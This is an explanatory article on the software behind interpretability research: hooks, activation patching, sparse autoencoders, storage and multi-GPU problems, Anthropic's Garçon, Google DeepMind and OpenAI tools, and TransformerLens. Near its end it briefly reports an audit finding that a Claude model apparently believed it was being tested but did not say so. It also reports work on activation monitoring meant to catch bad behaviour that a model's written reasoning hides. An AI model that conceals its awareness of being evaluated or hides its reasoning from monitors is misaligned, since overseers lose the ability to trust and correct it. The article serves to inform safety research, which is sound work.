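# Interpretability Software Inside Frontier AI Labs and in the Open

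## What interpretability experiments need from software

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A large language model contains billions of weights, which are numbers set by training, so even its developers do not know in advance how it arrives at an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for reverse engineering such a network: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. All three need software that can record the values inside a running model, change them and sort through the results. AI companies build their own, such as Garçon, Anthropic's internal server for examining models, while academics and independent researchers mostly rely on public software libraries.

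### Layers, the residual stream and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give, each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own). Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add their results to it, and this running sum is the residual stream:

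$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ at one token, $a_l$ is what attention adds, and $m_l$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one point along this route, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the fifth token. Unlike weights, activations change with each prompt. Ordinary code for running a model discards most of them once the next layer has used them.

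Researchers usually access activations through a hook, a function they attach to a named point in the model. The reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes how this works in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. PyTorch calls the hook each time a component has computed its output, and if the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. Researchers can therefore use the same mechanism to read an activation or change it.

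### One experiment on one sentence

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures what happens to the output. A worked example comes from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a public interpretability library, which uses the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". Both prompts have 15 tokens, counting a start marker, which gives every position in one a counterpart in the other. The measured quantity is the logit difference:

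$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

On the clean prompt, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.337, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.337} \approx 28$). On the corrupted prompt, the difference is −3.202.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position. The saved values are the activation cache.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its logit difference.
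3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with a hook that overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one position with the saved clean value. The later layers compute onward from the altered value.
4. Express the new logit difference as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

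An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the patched run gave both names equal scores, the effect would be 3.202 / 6.539, or about 0.49.

The tutorial repeats the third step for all 12 layers and 15 positions, 180 patched runs in total, on a batch of eight such prompts. In the early layers, only patching at the second name matters, and it restores nearly the whole difference. At layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final token, "to", where the model has to produce its answer. Patching the positions in between has little effect. Information about the second name evidently moves from its position to the final token, but the experiment does not show what that information is. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the model could be moving either the name itself or the fact that the name is a repeat, and the plot would look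 the same.

The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with language. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they suffice to restore the answer, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If two components must both work, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer.

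The method of corruption can change the results of activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares swapping the key words with adding random noise to them. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as word swaps. The paper recommends word swaps because noise may push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

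A careful researcher therefore runs many variants, and each patched activation requires another pass through the model. Nanda proposed an approximation, attribution patching, that estimates the effects of all the patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. He estimated that it reduces computation about 30,000-fold when patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation works fairly well for small activations, such as a head's output, but badly for the whole residual stream. Software that supports it has to provide both activations and gradients at the hooked points.

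### Sparse autoencoders and features

Patching shows where information sits in a model but not what else is stored there. Single neurons are poor units for finding that out because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues discuss in their review. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

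A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $D$ numbers and computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

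ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features can be switched off on any given token. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

Training adjusts the $W$ and $b$ values to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_{i} \rVert_2\right]$$

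The first term measures reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A feature is a learned direction $W^{dec}_i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, out of as many as 34 million. But not every learned direction is useful. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

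### Five jobs

Patching and SAEs together require software that does five things. It must read and replace activations, store them in a form that later analysis can use, and train feature dictionaries such as SAEs. It must also display the features, usually on a page that shows the texts where each one is most active, because a person who spent one minute on each of 34 million features would need about 64 years without a break. Finally, it must do all this on models too large for one GPU, the type of processor that runs them.

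The John and Mary experiment needs very little storage. Each residual-stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so a full clean cache of 15 tokens and 12 layers takes about half a megabyte at four bytes per number. Storage matters more when training an SAE, which needs activations from millions or billions of tokens.

### What saving everything would take

Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The residual stream alone then takes up the following space, with 1 TB as a trillion bytes:

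| Saved activations | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 8,192 bytes | 16,384 bytes |
| One token, all 32 layers | 262,144 bytes | 524,288 bytes |
| One billion tokens, one layer | 8.2 TB | 16.4 TB |
| One billion tokens, all 32 layers | 262 TB | 524 TB |

The text itself would fit in about 2 GB. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), which trained 256 SAEs on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, counts two bytes per token of text, so a single layer's activations are 4,096 times as large as the text that produced them. Also saving the separate outputs of attention and the MLP would triple the 16-bit total to 786 TB. Saving the activations of the 14,336 neurons inside each MLP would add another 918 TB.

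Reading the data back is also a problem. An SAE is small and trains quickly, so the disk has to supply data fast. At 500 MB per second, which He and colleagues give as the minimum speed for this approach, one pass through 262 TB takes six days.

A billion tokens is also modest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained SAEs at Google DeepMind on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Storing activations at 32-bit precision took about 110 TB for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 19,000 TB for all layers and points of the 2B and 9B models together. The team still judged storage cheaper than recomputing, because it wanted to retrain SAEs at will and keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as computing them one more time. This reasoning applies to an organisation that already owns the disks.

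He and colleagues instead generated activations as they went. The language model fills a buffer, the SAE trains on its contents in random order, and the model refills the buffer once half has been used. This let them train on an 8-billion-parameter model with one Nvidia A100 GPU, where saving the activations in advance would have taken about 2 TB of disk. The drawback is that training a second SAE of a different width at the same point requires computing the same activations again.

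A middle option is to save fewer activations and reuse them, or to compress them. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that a run can replay a smaller saved set many times with little loss of reconstruction quality, in the best cases cutting several terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes. Compression needs more care. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) retrained SAEs on compressed activations from GPT-2 small and counted how many of the original features came back. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits kept 60.6% of them, while retraining on uncompressed data with a different random seed kept only 23.0%. Storing activations in 4 bits without rescaling kept 15.6%, and rescaling each coordinate first raised that to 38.0%. His training runs were small, and the percentages changed with nearly every setting he varied. Even at 4 bits, a billion tokens from all of Llama 3 8B's layers would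 fill about 66 TB.

Some methods, such as cross-layer transcoders, cannot avoid the problem by working on one layer at a time, because they imitate the MLPs of many layers together and need activations from every layer at once. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a public library for training these transcoders, reports that the activations usually take up several terabytes. The library stores them in compressed chunks.

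### From one GPU to many

Llama 3 8B takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one large GPU. Researchers can then hold the whole model in a single process in a notebook, an interactive document where they run code piece by piece. A PyTorch hook on any layer receives the complete activation, and whatever the hook returns goes to the next layer.

The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes about 810 GB. Sixteen GPUs with 80 GB each can hold it, usually in two machines, with a separate process controlling each GPU. Engineers may give each GPU some of the layers, in which case a hook on layer 20 works only in the process that has layer 20. Or they may use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer's weights across the GPUs. Each MLP in this model has 53,248 neurons, so each of the sixteen GPUs computes 3,328 of them, and a hook receives only that slice. To change neuron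 30,000 (counting from zero), the code must change local position 48 on the tenth GPU. A slice is a valid array, so a script written for one GPU may save the wrong data without raising an error.

Developers have handled activations that are split across GPUs in several ways. The code behind *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a method for training models to reason, splits the tokens of a text across GPUs. Its hook runs on every GPU, captures the local piece of the activation, and then gathers the pieces into the full activation, which requires communication between GPUs. The library in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) avoids that communication during the run by labelling each piece with its place in the whole, so that users can join the pieces afterwards. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes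 another problem, which arises in training. Training setups often discard activations to save memory and compute them again later, so a hook runs twice and can count the same activation twice.

As late as April 2026, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* called interpretability methods largely incompatible with realistic use of several GPUs for models above 10 billion parameters. The paper introduces a system meant to fix this, so it may be somewhat harsh on earlier tools. But the engineering obstacle is real, and it grows when the model runs inside an inference engine, a program built to serve many requests at high speed.

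### Weights, computing power and software

An outside researcher may be unable to repeat a lab's experiment for lack of the weights, the computing power or the software. Templeton and colleagues write that Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet closed for safety and competitive reasons, and they do not report the model's size. Public libraries cannot attach hooks to a model unless its owner releases it or allows that kind of access.

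Researchers can lack the computing power they need even when a model's weights are free to download. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute to produce their SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. They published the SAEs, so others studying those models don't have to train their own.

A university group with the Llama 3 405B weights and sixteen suitable GPUs still needs code that finds the right slice of a layer, changes it and puts the results back together. Good software can also help a group do more with limited resources, as attribution patching and on-the-fly generation do. Researchers inside a frontier lab usually have the weights, the computing power and the software, so an outsider can't tell from a lab's result alone which of the three they would need to match it.

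## Garçon: Anthropic's internal server for examining models

Anthropic built Garçon so that its researchers could examine a model spread over several machines much as they would examine a small one in a notebook. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in a short article that the company released that December alongside *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's tooling still comes from that article.

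### Servers, probe points and the save context

Garçon runs the model on a server, which receives instructions from the researcher's notebook. To launch a server, a researcher supplies a name and the path to a saved model in Anthropic's storage, and the launch program detects the model's configuration and the number of GPUs it needs. The researcher then connects from a notebook or a script and gets an object that stands in for the remote model. A single notebook command can both launch the server and connect to it. The command names the server after the model's path, so running the same cell again reconnects to the existing server instead of starting a second one. Servers launched this way shut down after an hour without use.

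Each model has a set of probe points, which are named places where a researcher can read or change an activation. The name "layers.4.mlp.post_activation", for example, refers to the neurons of layer 4's MLP after their activation function. The following code, adapted from an example in the article, switches off neuron 123 in layer 4:

```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")

def switch_off(save_ctx, tensor):
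    tensor[:, :, 123] = 0
    return tensor

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.4.mlp.pre_activation"]
logits = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(switch_off)])
```

A probe function takes two arguments, a save context and `tensor`, the array of activations at the probe point, here arranged by prompt, token and neuron. If the function returns an array, it replaces the original, as with a PyTorch hook. The save context is a container on the server where the function can store data. After the run, the researcher calls `rmodel.recordings()` to fetch the saved data, sorted by probe point. The server keeps separate save contexts for each connection, so several people can share one loaded model.

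This is enough for activation patching. In the John and Mary experiment, one probe function would save the residual stream during the clean run, and another would return the saved values during the corrupted run. Garçon can also run backward passes, which attribution patching requires, on a loss function the researcher supplies. It gives access to the model's weights under similar names.

Elhage and colleagues call the probe interface flexible but somewhat unwieldy. To look at even one activation, a researcher has to create a probe, run the model and then retrieve the result. They compare the interface to assembly language, the low-level code on which programmers build more convenient languages. A more convenient wrapper called `easy_garcon`, for studying the activations of a single text, already existed in 2021 and was enough for many experiments.

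### One request from notebook to GPUs

The server runs one process for each GPU, and each process has a number, called its rank. A request to switch off a neuron passes through them as follows:

1. The notebook packs the probe function into bytes with cloudpickle, a Python library. Python's standard tool, pickle, usually stores only a function's name and the file that defines it, which would be useless to a server that lacks the file. Cloudpickle can pack the code itself, so researchers can write a function in a notebook cell and use it on the server at once.
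2. The process with rank 0 receives the request over the network. No other process deals with the notebook directly.
3. Rank 0 broadcasts the request to every other process.
4. All the processes execute it in lockstep, each computing its own part of the model. When the computation reaches the probe point, the function sets the neuron to zero, and the later layers work from the altered activation.
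5. If the request calls for data, a gather operation collects the pieces from the GPUs that hold them, and rank 0 sends the result to the notebook.

GPUs that share a model need to run in lockstep because they constantly exchange partial results, and an exchange finishes only when every process involved takes part. If the request went only to the GPU with layer 4, that GPU would soon stall while waiting for the others.

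Garçon routes data between machines, so the researcher doesn't need to know which machine holds layer 4. The article describes this routing only in outline. In particular, it doesn't explain how a function that edits neuron 123 finds the right slice when several GPUs split one layer.

Garçon lets users send arbitrary code to the server, which suits a tool for trusted colleagues. Anyone who can connect can run any Python code that the server's processes have permission to run, and can also request the model's weights. A company could hardly give strangers that access. A public service such as NDIF, which runs academics' experiments on shared models, needs tighter limits on what its users send.

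### Why the work happens on the server

Elhage and colleagues' first design aim for Garçon was to capture only the activations a researcher requests. They rejected the simpler approach of saving every activation during a run for later inspection because large models produce too much data. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3 8B's residual stream, layer outputs and MLP neurons would take up about 1.7 GB for a single 1,000-token text.

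The second aim was to let researchers reduce data before it leaves the server. They often want only one token position or a summary, such as a vector's length. If the probe function computes the length on the server, the notebook receives one number instead of the whole vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B.

The third aim was to keep a running state on the server across many inputs. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know which pieces of training text most strongly activate each MLP neuron, since those texts suggest what the neuron responds to. Finding them may mean running millions of texts through the model. With Garçon, a probe function at each MLP layer keeps a table in its save context of the ten highest activations so far for each neuron. For each new batch of text, the function updates the table with any higher activations and returns nothing, so the model runs as normal. The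 researcher fetches the tables at the end.

For Llama 3 8B and a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, the neuron activations take up 918 TB. The tables that replace them, which list the top ten activations for each of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, take up about 55 MB, at 12 bytes per entry for the value and its place in the text. Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning the full activations for every text would make the job orders of magnitude slower.

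All three aims make the server more complicated to use, because researchers must decide before a run what they want from it. If they think of a new question afterwards, they have to run the model again. For a model that fills several machines, rerunning it usually still takes fewer resources than storing everything in case it proves useful.

### What it cost and what it gave

Garçon itself took about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on software that Anthropic had already written to train and run large models.

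By the time of the article, Elhage and colleagues were using Garçon for essentially all of their interpretability work, and other teams at the company were using it to explore models occasionally. The researchers used it even for models that would have fit in a notebook, partly because one interface worked for every model and partly because it shortened what Julia programmers call "time to first plot", the wait between starting work and seeing a first result. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU can be slow, and Garçon servers could keep popular models loaded for anyone to use. The article gives no timings, so the size of this benefit is the team's own impression. But a shorter wait plausibly matters a great deal in exploratory work, where researchers use each plot to choose the next experiment.

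### A design that labs could use

Anthropic published Garçon's design but not its code. Elhage and colleagues explained that the implementation was closely tied to the company's model code and infrastructure, and they invited people at other machine learning labs who wanted to build something similar to contact them.

A lab that trained large models in 2021 already had most of what Garçon depended on: model code that ran across many GPUs, a way to reserve those GPUs, shared storage for trained models and fast communication between processes. Its engineers could read the article and add the rest in perhaps another thousand lines of code. A university group would have had to build that infrastructure first, and it had less reason to, because an ordinary PyTorch hook in a notebook was enough for models that fit on one GPU.

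Releasing the code might not have helped academics much, since it would not have run outside Anthropic. But it would have shown practical details that the article omits, such as how Garçon handles split layers.

Academics benefited more from Nanda, who had used Garçon while on Anthropic's interpretability team. He left to do independent research and, as he recalls in the documentation of TransformerLens, became extremely frustrated with the open-source alternatives. He wrote that library for small and medium models and modelled its core features on Garçon. It gave outsiders a similar way of working with activations, but not a server for models that need several machines.

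### Anthropic's tools since 2021

Most of what Anthropic has disclosed since then about how its researchers access model internals comes from job advertisements. These are reasonable evidence of what a company wants to build but weaker evidence of what it already runs, and they contain almost no technical detail.

Anthropic listed Garçon as a representative project in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, published after its October 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. The company described Garçon as a way to access a language model's internals from a Jupyter notebook, and argued that the main obstacle to interpreting language models had become primarily one of engineering. In another version of the advertisement, Anthropic sought engineers to build tools that would help other teams apply interpretability to model safety.

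Anthropic advertised the position again in March 2026, and by then the work had grown. In the new listing, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic says the team runs "a customized inference stack", meaning its own version of the software that runs models. Daily analysis depends on services that can edit activations in the middle of a forward pass, for example to add a steering vector. Listed projects include a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations, and a system for steering models at scale. Anthropic compares the steering system to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which it held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Anthropic also acknowledges that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck".

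The amounts of data suggest how much the scale of the work has grown. In 2021 a Garçon experiment commonly handled tens of gigabytes. One petabyte is a million gigabytes, enough to hold the residual stream of Llama 3 8B at every layer for almost 4 billion tokens. The comparison is loose because the Garçon figure describes a single experiment and the petabyte figure describes a whole pipeline.

The March 2026 advertisement still lists Garçon among its representative projects, but the present system may work differently from the one in the 2021 article and may no longer use the same code. Advertisements often list past achievements, and a team may keep a name after replacing all the software. Anthropic has not published how the customized inference stack divides a model across GPUs, how many researchers can share one copy of the model, or how much slower the stack runs when researchers edit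 activations.

In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for engineers to join a new infrastructure effort within its interpretability team. *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* lists projects that include building a hardened environment where researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models, managing petabytes of research data, and letting researchers schedule their own computing jobs. The 2021 article barely mentions security, and a server that accepts any code a colleague sends is hard to reconcile with strict protection of valuable weights. The advertisement says a new hire would design the hardened environment, so it was probably unfinished then.

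Research papers provide firmer evidence that the tools work on current models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic must therefore have been able to extract large numbers of activations from a frontier model, both to train the translators and to carry out the audit in time for the release. The researchers released their training code, along with trained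 translators for popular open models, so outsiders can repeat the method on those models but not on Claude.

The purpose of this access has also changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One priority is white-box monitoring, which the team wants to use during training and deployment to catch bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring the text alone less reliable. White-box monitoring software has to read activations while a model is training or serving users, whereas Garçon in 2021 gave up some speed for flexibility because researchers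 used it to explore.

### Google DeepMind: the same needs in JAX

Google DeepMind has been more open about the programming techniques behind its tools. In April 2024, its interpretability team published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which has a long section on infrastructure. The team works in JAX, a Google library that compiles Python code into a fast program before running it. Compilation makes large models efficient but harder to interrupt and inspect.

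The team first considered Harvest, which lets a programmer tag values inside a JAX computation and then read or overwrite them. To change an activation in a way that depends on its value, a researcher had to run the model once to fetch the activation and again to insert the edited version. Inserting an SAE at every layer took one forward pass per layer, because each insertion changes what the next layer receives. Attaching functions to named points avoids these repeated passes, and the team cited Garçon and TransformerLens as examples. The team judged this approach powerful enough but clumsier to write than necessary.

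Its alternative lets the researcher write an ordinary loop. The model runs until it reaches a tagged activation, then pauses. The loop receives the activation's layer number, name and value, and the researcher's code can replace the value before the model resumes. The team built this with greenlets, which are pieces of a program that can pass control to each other within a single thread.

A second technique let the team add tags throughout model code that belonged to other engineers, who might not want the tags there. A private copy of the code would soon have fallen out of date, so the team wrote software that finds chosen lines when the program loads and replaces them with tagged versions, without changing the original files. The method needs thorough tests because the owners may change the code around a replaced line and alter that line's meaning.

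The third technique saved memory by applying Garçon's rule of capturing only what a researcher requests to a compiled system. JAX can compile a model quickly if the code describes one layer and repeats it in a loop, but requesting one layer's activations then made the program store those of every layer. The team changed the loop to carry an empty array and fill it only at the requested layer. In preliminary tests on medium-sized models such as Pythia 12B, programs with this loop compiled several times faster than those with each layer written out separately, and ran about as efficiently.

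Google DeepMind's *Mishax* later made the first two techniques public. It is a small library, with 19 commits from four contributors at a software index's last count, and its worked example uses Gemma. Academics can run Mishax, unlike Garçon, but it provides techniques for modifying model code and doesn't include a shared server.

Another public tool from the company does not use hooks. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) presents a JAX library that represents a model as a data structure whose parts match the steps of its computation. A researcher intervenes by selecting a part and inserting or replacing a component, much as one would edit a nested list. Treescope displays the resulting structure in a notebook. This approach works well when someone has written the model in Penzai's format or converted it to that format.

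In 2025 Google DeepMind began hiring for an applied interpretability team that would use model internals to make models safer in production, so the company planned to use such methods on its commercial Gemini models. Its public code does not show what software researchers use to access Gemini's activations, or whether it resembles Mishax.

### OpenAI: a debugger for small models

OpenAI has disclosed the least about tools for its largest models. In March 2024 it released *Transformer Debugger*, which its Superalignment team built to investigate specific behaviours of small language models. A user can ask why a model produced one token rather than another, or why an attention head attended to a particular token. The tool identifies the neurons, heads and SAE features that contributed and shows automatically generated explanations of them. The user can also change them and see the effect without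 writing code.

Like Garçon, the debugger separates the interface from the model. A web page communicates with an activation server, which runs the model and can swap its neurons for SAE features. The published instructions use GPT-2 small, which fits easily on one GPU. The release shows how OpenAI's researchers liked to explore circuits in 2024, but not much about how they handle a model spread over many machines.

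In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards under protocols that include a secure on-site environment. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, so OpenAI can probably expose at least some model internals to a visiting assessor. OpenAI has not made public whether it does so through a general server like Garçon or through software prepared for each assessment.

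## TransformerLens: a public library for small and medium models

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic, and first called it EasyTransformer. In *Transformer Lens*, an early version of the documentation, he recalls that people outside the labs already had good public software for running and training models. He names DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, and HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models and publishes code to run them. But he found very little software for studying a model's internals. Version 1.0 of TransformerLens came out in January 2023, according to the *transformer-lens* page on the package index piwheels.

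Nanda mainly wanted to keep the delay between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research would feel like play. He also thought many important problems needed only a small model and a free online notebook. Working at this scale allowed a much simpler design than Garçon's. TransformerLens loads the model into the notebook's own process, so researchers don't have to launch a server or send their code to another machine.

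### Hook points and the activation cache

The library's original model class, HookedTransformer, has a named hook point at nearly every step of the computation. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream entering layer 5, counting from zero, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` to that layer's attention pattern, which records how much each token attends to the others. An ordinary PyTorch hook gives access only to a component's inputs and outputs, so it can miss intermediate values like the attention pattern.

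Researchers mostly use two methods. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits together with an activation cache. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached to chosen hook points. The following code carries out one patch from the John and Mary experiment:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
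clean = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, 10] = cache[hook.name][:, 10]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_pre", patch)]
)
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
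john = model.to_single_token(" John")
diff = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
```

The prompts differ only at position 10, which holds "John" in the clean prompt and "Mary" in the corrupted one. The function `patch` replaces the corrupted activation there with the clean one. Looping the last few lines over every layer and position would produce all 180 patched runs. `run_with_hooks` detaches the function when the run ends, so it doesn't change later runs, as a PyTorch hook would if a researcher forgot to remove it.

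By default, `run_with_cache` saves all activations, whereas Garçon saves only those a researcher requests. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the full cache takes up roughly 10 MB, and the researcher can reuse it for new questions without rerunning the model. The default is less practical for larger models and longer texts. In Llama 3 8B, the attention patterns alone for a 1,000-token text take up about 2 GB at 16-bit precision, and they quadruple in size when the text doubles in length. Researchers can pass a filter to save activations only at the hook points they need.

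### One implementation for every model

Developers of open models use different names for similar parts. In HuggingFace's code, GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h` and Llama's are in `model.layers`. Nanda avoided this problem by writing a single transformer with settings that let it reproduce many GPT-style models. `from_pretrained` copies a model's published weights into this common implementation. As he explains in TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, a researcher could then repeat an experiment on another model by changing only the name in the loading command. The drawback he saw at the time was that code covering so many variants was hard to read.

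HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights by default to make them easier to analyse. In GPT-2, a step called layer norm comes before each attention part, each MLP and the final calculation of the logits. It subtracts the mean of a vector $x$, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by learned numbers $\gamma$ and adds learned numbers $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}$$

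The model then multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The learned parts of layer norm can merge with these weights:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \left(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\right)\hat{x} + \left(W\beta + b\right)$$

Folding layer norm means storing the two bracketed terms on the right as the new weights and bias, so only the subtraction and division remain when the model runs. The library also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the vectors attention and the MLPs add to it have a mean of zero. This doesn't change GPT-2's predictions because layer norm subtracts the mean anyway. The library also centres the matrix that produces the logits, which shifts every logit for a token position by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

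These changes simplify direct logit attribution, a method that divides a logit among the parts of the model that contributed to it. The final residual stream is a sum of those parts' outputs. A researcher who has folded in layer norm can therefore multiply each term by the output matrix and divide by the standard deviation from that run to calculate how much each attention head favoured "Mary" over "John".

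The processed model makes the same predictions as the original, apart from rounding, but many of its internal values differ. The logits for "Mary" and "John" shift by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The mean of the residual stream also changes. Researchers who compare activations from TransformerLens with those from HuggingFace's code therefore need to know which processing steps TransformerLens applied.

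### Slow additions and imperfect copies

To add a new architecture, a contributor had to reproduce its computation inside TransformerLens, and a small mistake could make the copy differ from the original. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer who became lead maintainer in April 2024, spoke with about a dozen users. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many people did not know how to add a model and that contributors had trouble making the library's logits match HuggingFace's. Missing models were among the most common complaints.

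Later releases corrected some of the mismatches. TransformerLens' *Releases* reports that version 2.9.0, from November 2024, made a number of models behave more like their HuggingFace versions. The same release fixed strange output from Bloom models that appeared when the library reused stored values to speed up text generation.

Such errors are hard to notice because a model with a slightly wrong position encoding can still write fluent text, and a patching experiment on it will still produce a plot. The risk was probably lower for the small models used in most early studies, since the project already tested the smaller members of each model family against real weights. Meyer said such testing was hard for families such as Llama, whose smallest model then had 7 billion parameters.

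He described three possible ways to support more models: a general wrapper around HuggingFace's models, plugins that people could publish separately, and settings that let models share more of the library's code. He expected none of them to be the solution. The library now has a wrapper and a plugin system.

### Who uses the library

The TransformerLens README lists eight research works that used the library. They include Nanda and colleagues' study of how small networks suddenly learn to generalise, and Conmy and colleagues' method for finding circuits automatically. Most of the eight date from 2023, so the list is better evidence of the library's early influence than of its present use.

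The library is also important in teaching. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, uses it for interpretability exercises, including one based on sentences like the John and Mary example. Callum McDougall, who wrote the tutorials, called the library invaluable to the course in a comment on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Another commenter there, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it, including some from Meta and the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Both commenters were supporting a funding request, but anyone can check Ali's count because the repositories are public.

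### A few maintainers and a small budget

Joseph Bloom, listed with Nanda as an author in the library's citation entry, had asked Meyer to take over. Meyer began part time. In his first month, he and other contributors dealt with every waiting code submission and merged about 30, from around 20 people.

In 2025 Meyer sought money on Manifund for the wrapper, TransformerBridge. He asked for $10,000 to work on it for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, which would have let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested the application, funded the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

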